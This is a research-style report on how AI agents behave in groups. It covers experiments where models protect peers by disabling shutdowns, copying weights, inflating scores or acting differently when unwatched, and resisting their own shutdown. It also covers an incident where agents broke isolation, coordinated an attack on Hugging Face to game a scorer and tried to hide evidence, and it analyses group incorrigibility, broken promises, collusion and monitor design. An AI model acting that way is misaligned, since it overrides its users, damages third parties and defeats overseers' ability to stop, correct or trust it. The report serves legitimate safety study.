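All eight models sometimes protected the peer by inflating its scores, disabling its shutdown, copying its weights to another server or following the rules less closely when they believed nobody was watching. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a cooperative peer in 99.7% of trials and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97%. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused the task openly, called the shutdown unethical and argued that its peer deserved an appeal.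 An open refusal is easier to correct than covert protection because the operator knows about it.

Knowing about a peer also made models more likely to resist their own shutdown. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found the same effect in a separate experiment.

| Model | Resisted own shutdown, no peer | Resisted own shutdown, peer present | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 31% | Kahn |
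| GPT-4o | 1% | 43% | Yang |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2% | 83% | Yang |

A test without a peer would have found almost no resistance in any of these models.

Potter and colleagues found that models protected even uncooperative peers, but were more protective of those with a history of cooperation. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five of the models, confirmed the direction of this effect in most scenarios but not its size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The original team also got different results when it ran that model again, so the figure of 99.7% may not describe the model's current behaviour.

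The experiment shows that a record of past cooperation can lead an agent to disobey its user. It does not show a partnership emerging, because the researchers wrote the history and the trust score themselves.

### Loyalty, caution or confusion

The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the AI and the human did not receive significantly different levels of protection. This is evidence against the models having a special loyalty to other AI systems, but they could still have been loyal to a particular colleague, whether human or AI.

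A model may also save a peer's weights because they look valuable. In one run that the follow-up reproduces in full, the user asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to clear a server's disk. The model called the weights "critical" and copied them elsewhere before deleting everything. The company's notice had not forbidden this, and a careful human administrator might have done the same.

In another scenario, the instructions in the notice partly conflicted. The model had to transfer all essential files, but also to transfer only files updated in 2025 or later. The weights dated from 2024, so a model that treated them as essential could not follow both instructions. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts to avoid its own shutdown to a similar conflict between instructions to allow the shutdown and to finish its maths problems.

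Confusion does not explain every case. In one run of the transfer scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the file's date so that the file would qualify, and told the user it had done so because of the peer's "high trust score". In the replication, another model classified Kimi K2.5's reasoning in the runs where Kimi misbehaved, and labelled 99% of them as cases where Kimi recognised that its action conflicted with its instructions and gave a justification.

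Training may change the form of this behaviour without reducing it much. The replication tested the small model OLMo-3-7B at three stages of training, and the combined rate of the four kinds of misbehaviour stayed between 15.1% and 17.5%. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, which would have looked like a large improvement in a test that measured only copying. But the rate of following the rules only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%.

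### An attack that spread among peers

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. OpenAI intended to keep them isolated, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for the research organisation METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

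Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent recognised that attacking outside infrastructure went beyond its task. Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that it then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

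Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Participation rose from about 20% after one agent confirmed a way to read Hugging Face's files. The agents learned of this method and of their peers' participation at about the same time, so either peer influence or the new opportunity could explain the rise.

These agents were also not a typical sample. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was looking for ways to cheat, so its peers may only have helped it justify what it was already inclined to do. At least one agent declined to join, according to a discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, which quotes the agent calling the activity malicious.

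The agents developed a hierarchy that no designer had assigned. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a larger budget. This newcomer, which the report calls PHASEONE[big], sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it.

The agents were well organised, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had cheated. They spent days looking for ways to hide the evidence, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) points out that a group can coordinate well while holding false beliefs and pursuing goals that nobody authorised.

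### Agents that gave up their own tasks

News coverage in November 2026 highlighted cases from METR's August report in which agents risked or gave up their own tasks for the group. Some volunteered to disable the program they were supposed to attack, to test whether an easier version would replace it. Others ended their runs early so the group could learn about the scorer.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent that wrote, "We should obey collective". It tried to delay, but the other agents apparently convinced it to run an experiment that would make it fail its own task.

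Many of these agents had little to lose. The recruiters PHASEONE[big] appointed looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets. One recruiter argued that its target would lose no score because the target had already seen an answer obtained by cheating. The agent that tried to delay is better evidence of a real sacrifice, because it seems to have preferred to continue.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. If models protect their peers, any investigation that depends on them has a serious weakness.

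### What could explain the agents' conduct

Reward-seeking explains much of the attack. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents most often joined to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Reward-seeking is a weaker explanation for an agent that ended its own run, since that agent could no longer benefit from what the others learned. It also does not explain why a model would protect a peer whose survival did not affect the model's own score.

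Deference could explain both the attack and the sacrifices. Developers train some agents as subagents, which carry out work that another agent assigns. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training was important in making its agents defer to one another. An agent with this habit might obey PHASEONE[big] much as it would a legitimate coordinator.

The sociologist Or Rubin suggests three explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), but stresses that they are hypotheses. Models may give in to persistent pressure because their training rewards agreeableness. They may imitate the solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing, or they may have learned from multi-agent training that helping the group earns reward.

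Wijk and colleagues also found that agents were generally inclined to help "peers". Most of the agents had interacted with one another for a few days at most, so this looks more like a readiness to help any similar agent than loyalty to a particular partner.

An agent's stated reasons cannot establish why it behaved as it did, because it may give whatever justification fits the situation. Changing one condition at a time and observing how the agent's behavior changes would be more informative.

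| Change | Result | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the peer with an unknown agent | Help falls sharply | Loyalty to a particular peer |
| Guarantee the agent's own score | Help stops | Reward-seeking |
| Compare versions with and without subagent training | Only the trained version obeys | Learned deference |
| Show other agents refusing to join | The agent also refuses | Imitation of peers |
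| Describe the same situation without words such as "peer" or "collective" | Help falls | Imitation of familiar stories |
| Replace the peer's weights with an equally valuable database | The model saves both | Protection of valuable files |

The follow-up to the shutdown experiments includes several such controls. In one, the model has the same history of cooperation with an AI agent and a human, but has room to save only one of two important files, the agent's weights or the human's data. Some models avoided the choice by moving other company files to make room for both. The researchers then added a version that made this harder.

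### Training trade-offs

If interaction during training produces these habits, developers have to decide which kinds of interaction to reward. Anderson sets out three options in an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation.

| Training | What it rewards | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | Helping other agents complete a shared task | Agents drop their own task for the group's, or communicate in ways people cannot read |
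| Relative performance | Contributing more than other members of the team | Agents exaggerate their work, claim credit for others' work or hide what they did |
| Competitive | Beating other agents | Agents exploit, threaten or try to control one another |

OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack supports the first concern, and the cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena support the last. The concern about relative performance is mainly a prediction from the incentives.

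Avoiding one of these harms may make another more likely. An agent that resists a group's influence is less likely to join an attack, but it may be harder to correct if it resists people in the same way. One that stays focused on its task may fight other agents over a shared codebase. Anderson doubts that having an AI grader penalise bad conduct during training would be enough, because agents have an incentive to hide the conduct from the grader as long as it still earns reward.

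Anderson further argues that groups of misbehaving agents tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence for this. Agents looked for others when they got stuck, but the group kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

### Correctable agents in an uncorrectable group

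AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets authorised people stop or change it. Anderson cites a result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that individually corrigible agents can be incorrigible as a group.

A constructed example shows how this is possible. Suppose n agents keep a service running. Each stops as soon as an operator tells it to, but each also has the job of restarting any other agent that has stopped. The operator needs m seconds to stop one agent, and the others need r seconds to restart it. The operator reaches the last agent (n − 1)m seconds after stopping the first, so all of them can be down at once only if

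(n − 1)m < r.

With three agents and m = 10, the restart must take more than 20 seconds. With 700 agents and one second for each, it must take more than 699 seconds, or almost 12 minutes. If the agents restart one another faster than that, the operator can never shut down the whole group this way, even though every agent obeys every order to stop.

The example depends on three assumptions:

1. The operator can stop only one agent at a time.
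2. An order to stop one agent does not forbid the others to restart it.
3. A restarted agent goes back to its old job, including restarting others.

A switch that stops every agent at once removes the first assumption, and a rule that no agent may undo another's correction removes the second, but only if the agents follow it. The models that protected their peers from shutdown broke this kind of rule. If two agents each accept their own shutdown but block the other's, each will appear corrigible when tested alone, but an operator may be unable to stop either while both are running.

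### How stable roles can help

Stable roles can also make agents safer. Dominance relationships reduced damaging fights among the learning agents in Chicken Coop. Predictable behavior is easier to monitor. If agent B has yielded a machine to agent A for weeks and suddenly locks A out, an operator has a reason to check whether B's instructions, memory or model have changed.

Clear roles may help agents work together. Anthropic reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Even in the Hugging Face attack, agents used signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with one another's work, though the signals did not prevent every conflict.

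Some teams might benefit from deferring more to their experts. Infobae describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams performed worse than their most capable member, even when they knew which member was the expert. They tended to average the expert's opinion with everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Deferring to PHASEONE[big], however, helped a forbidden project grow. An agent can follow another's judgement on a technical question without letting it decide what the group is allowed to do.

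## Changing the relation: messages, reputation, contracts and arbiters

Designers can influence the relationship that develops between two agents by changing what the agents know about each other, what they gain from their actions, or who settles their disputes. People have long-established institutions for all of this, but according to Anthropic, AI agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to".

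### Messages that bind nobody

The simplest measure is to let agents talk before they act. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody, cannot be verified and does not directly change the payoffs. Such a message can still change what each agent expects the other to do.

Much of the effect of cheap talk depends on the game. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, reject both some economists' assumption that it generally leads to efficient outcomes and others' view that nobody should ever believe it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, S = 0 and P = 1, an agent scores 3 points more if the other cooperates, whether the agent itself cooperates (3 instead of 0) or defects (4 instead of 1). It therefore wants the other to believe its promise to cooperate even if it plans to defect, so the promise carries no information.

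A message is more credible if the sender would want to follow through once the receiver believed it. In the Battle of the Sexes, an agent that announces it will go to the football does best by going if it expects the other to follow. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) showed that talk in games like this improves coordination but cannot make it complete if there is even a small conflict of interest.

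The payoffs of 10 and 7 used earlier illustrate this. Without talk or any cue to tell the players apart, each chooses its own favourite with probability 10/17. They meet 48% of the time and average v = 70/17, or about 4.1. Now let both first announce an event at the same time. If the announcements match, both go there, and otherwise they play as before. Each must be indifferent between announcing its favourite, which it does with probability x, and announcing the other event:

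10(1 − x) + vx = 7x + v(1 − x), which gives x = 100/149, or about 0.67.

The players now meet 71% of the time and earn about 6.1 on average. This is an improvement, but it is well short of the 8.5 they would earn by taking turns, because each still holds out for the other to concede.

Talk can do more when interests nearly coincide. In a Stag Hunt, everyone does best if all cooperate, but an agent that cooperates alone gets the worst outcome. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) cites earlier work in which a one-word broadcast raised cooperation among four language-model agents from 0% to 96.7%. The paper adds agents that signal cooperation but then defect. Some models usually defected once they detected the betrayal, but others kept trying to cooperate, so the deceivers benefited.

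### Steadier play among friends, colleagues and firms

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* tests whether messages make agents' behaviour steadier over ten rounds. The four games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift (with payoffs ordered as in Chicken), the Stag Hunt and Harmony, where cooperating is always better. Besides the friend and colleague prompts described earlier, the researchers used a neutral prompt and three that cast the players as competing chief executives, company heads negotiating environmental policy, or representatives of two nations. They tested four small open-weight models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B). For each combination of model, game and prompt, 100 pairs exchanged a short sentence before every move and 100 pairs played without messages.

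On average, agents changed their move between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations and less steady in five. Four of those five used the friend prompt and one used the colleague prompt, so messages can make play less steady even when the agents are described as friends.

With messages, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also rose, from 42.2% to 72.3% of rounds. But unusual behavior by two models strongly affected the averages. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents and 83.2% of Granite agents changed their move every round, often in step with their partner. With messages, switching fell by only 14.5 points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon.

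The content of the messages also explains only part of the effect. When the researchers replayed Qwen's decisions with different text in the prompt, the partner's real message lowered expected switching by 12.9 points, and unrelated remarks about the sky and grass lowered it by 7.4. The researchers had prompted agents not to disclose their moves in their messages, so the experiment provides little evidence about promises.

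### Broken promises and misplaced trust

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested promises in single-round games. They told each of nine models what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its move. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios on average, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke them 72.9% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, and 38.4% of the time when the gain came at the group's expense. However, the researchers wrote the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make these promises.

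A second experiment, in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let groups of five agents make their own announcements over ten rounds. Each agent first wrote a private plan. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the plan.

One of the games, the Diner's Dilemma, shows what happens when models treat announcements differently. Five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 and costs 8, and a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner that switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in value and pays 6/5 = 1.2 more, for a net gain of 3.8, while each of the others loses 1.2. Each diner gets 3 if all order the cheap dish, but only 2 if all order the expensive one.

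| Lone agent and the other four | Lone agent's average payoff | Others' average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick among GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick among Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 among GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If the other four always ordered expensively, these payoffs imply that Llama ordered cheaply in about a third of rounds with GPT-5.2 and half with Claude. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted all ten. Announcing last, after seeing every other announcement, made Llama worse off.

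Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments and the other models did not. That explanation does not fit well with Llama's behaviour among its own copies, where it broke 98.4% of its promises by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. The copies earned almost the maximum of 3, so a count of broken promises does not show how much harm they did.

Claude and GPT-5.2 at first promised to order the cheap dish and then ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round, both were truthfully saying they would order the expensive dish, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0 on a five-point scale. Their honesty made them more predictable to each other, but they kept defecting and still earned only 2 per round.

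### Four mechanisms compared

Talk leaves defection the better move in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, therefore compare four mechanisms that can, in theory, make cooperation an equilibrium:

- **Repetition:** the same agents keep playing and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** agents change partners every round and see each new partner's recent record.
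- **Mediation:** agents can hand their move to a mediator that follows a published plan.
- **Contract:** agents agree on payments to one another that depend on their moves.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Traveler's Dilemma, the Trust Game and a Public Goods Game, and were told to maximise their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more gradually replaced those that earned less.

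| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, also with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, every model except the old GPT-4o nearly always defected. Contracts and mediation worked best in the mixed population, and selection made cooperation almost universal under all three mechanisms for which the researchers could simulate it. This is encouraging because competition could have favoured agents that exploit the others.

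However, the simulation changed only how common six existing models were. None could adapt to the mechanism or look for a new way to abuse it. Tewolde and colleagues leave agents built for that purpose to future work. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the results for repetition hardly changed when agents saw two or four rounds instead of three, but Liu and colleagues found that much longer records often reduced cooperation.

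### Reputation needs a lasting identity

An agent can use a stranger's reputation to predict how the stranger will behave. Reputation can also deter defection between agents that will never meet again, because later partners will see the record. This works only if agents can be recognized, the record is accurate, and good conduct earns better treatment.

The agents in *CoopEval* did not reward past cooperation. They cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. They did punish defection, defecting 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. But that partner's defection may itself have been a punishment, and a record of its actions alone does not show whether it was. Information about partners' earlier partners should help agents tell, yet agents that had it cooperated even less.

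Newer models can at least learn which source to distrust. In an experiment by Anthropic, an agent used reports from four scripted scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and the reports overlapped, so its lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As the lying rate rose, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The liar could not build up trust before deceiving the agent, or return under another name.

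Real agents may be able to do both. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma above can return as a trusted newcomer, it earns 4 per round instead of 3 and loses nothing. To deter this, a new identity would have to reduce the agent's payoff by more than 1 point, through a fee or a trial period in which others do not trust newcomers. Anthropic notes that an agent can be "forked or repurposed at will". If copies inherit the original's good name, an operator can use one well-behaved agent to win trust for many others. Attaching the record to the operator would prevent this, but the record would then also cover agents that behave differently, including later versions of the same model.

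### A penalty that changes the best reply

A contract changes the payoffs, so it can work between agents that have no shared history and do not trust each other. Suppose two agents face the same Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program takes F points from any agent that defects.

| Own payoff | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 4 − F | 1 − F |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 4 − F, so the penalty F must exceed T − R = 1. Against a defector, cooperating is at least as good if 0 ≥ 1 − F, so F must be at least P − S = 1. The thresholds happen to be equal here, so any penalty above 1 makes cooperation better whatever the other agent does.

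With other payoffs, a penalty may remove the temptation to exploit a partner but not the fear of being exploited. If S were −2, P − S would be 3, and a penalty of 2 would make cooperation the best reply to cooperation but leave defection the best reply to defection. Two agents that expected each other to cooperate would do so, while two that expected defection would keep defecting.

The thresholds stay the same if each defector's fine F goes to the other agent instead of being destroyed, because an agent's own move does not affect what it receives. Enforcement is harder, because the program can make mistakes and the agent must have something to lose, such as credits, machine time or its operator's money. If the program catches a defection with probability d and wrongly fines a cooperator with probability e, defecting raises an agent's expected fine by (d − e)F. With d = 0.9 and e = 0.1, F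 must exceed 1.25. If the program catches only half of defections and wrongly fines 40% of cooperators, F must exceed 10.

An enforceable contract can still be a bad deal for one side. In *CoopEval*, agents proposed and voted on their own contracts. Under these contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. In earlier work, contracts between learning agents let two players shut out a third. Training agents with randomised preferences avoids the need for an enforcer by changing what they learn to value, but it requires access to their training.

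### Mediators, arbiters and humans

A mediator can make cooperation safe without fines. Suppose it announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, but defect for the one that delegates if only one does. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns 3 and staying out earns at most 1. If the other agent stays out, delegating earns the same as defecting. The agents don't need to trust each other, but they must trust the mediator to follow its plan, and it must control their moves. Even so, weaker models did not always delegate. GPT-4o often chose not to, and averaged only 0.24 under mediation.

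An arbiter hears and decides a dispute that has already begun. Arbitration changes how each agent interprets the other's behaviour, because the arbiter can find out that two users gave conflicting instructions before either agent concludes that the other is sabotaging it. It also takes the decision away from agents with an interest in the result.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests why a single arbiter might do better than a vote. Four agents each had part of the evidence about a choice, such as whom to hire, and the facts all four knew favoured the wrong option. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These agents had no reason to mislead one another, but opponents in a dispute might withhold facts that hurt their case. An arbiter's criteria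 can also distort the work, as the fair judge's criteria seem to have done when the debating agents answered search questions.

A human can ask the users what they want, which the agents' instructions may not cover. The agents that asked for a human during the fight over the codebase recognised this. But the human needs authority over everyone involved, because one agent's user is not a neutral judge of another user's request.

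Waiting for an answer can also be a dilemma. If A pauses and B carries on, B may finish before anyone replies, so both have a reason to continue. The operator can solve this by freezing the disputed files for both agents as soon as either asks for help. An agent could then abuse requests for help to delay a competitor, so the operator needs to limit how long the freeze lasts or penalize frivolous requests.

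### Helping partners without helping colluders

Most of these measures work as well for a cartel as for a truce. In the earlier example of two sellers, either could gain about 300 once by undercutting the other, so an enforceable penalty above 300 would keep the price high even if they never met again. Such a contract solves their Prisoner's Dilemma just as it would for two coding agents, but the sellers' customers pay the higher price. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that cooperation can be collusion when the cooperating agents disregard others. *CoopEval* measures only the players' payoffs, so a successful cartel would get a high score.

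One proposal is to let operators read their agents' messages. Agents rarely need secrecy to take turns or explain a mistake, and Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on shared practices. Reading the messages makes explicit price agreements easier to detect. But sellers can match prices without messages, as Anthropic's sellers did, and published prices help a cartel notice undercutting quickly. It is therefore safer to share this information with auditors than among competitors.

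Another proposal would limit what agents may agree to without their users' permission. Agents could be free to pause, share machine time or restore each other's files, but would need approval to abandon a task, set prices or divide customers. This would have stopped the coding agents from settling their users' disagreement with a tournament. It does less to protect people outside the agreement, because a seller's user may willingly approve a cartel. Agreements that affect outsiders therefore need a rule that users cannot waive.

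A platform can also refuse to enforce certain contracts. It might enforce a promise not to delete another agent's work but not a promise to keep prices high. The price agreement would not be binding, so the sellers would have to sustain it through repeated dealings. Someone still has to judge which contracts harm outsiders. Agents can make this harder by disguising the purpose of an agreement, as Opus 5 did when it proposed dividing products instead of fixing prices.

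The weak results for reputation suggest a way to keep monitors independent. Cooperation in *CoopEval* fell sharply when agents kept changing partners, which is a drawback for agents that have to share a codebase but an advantage where safety depends on independence. An operator could give coding agents stable identities and long-term partners, while regularly reassigning their monitors and hiding the monitors' identities. This would make it harder for a monitor and the agent it checks to exchange favours.
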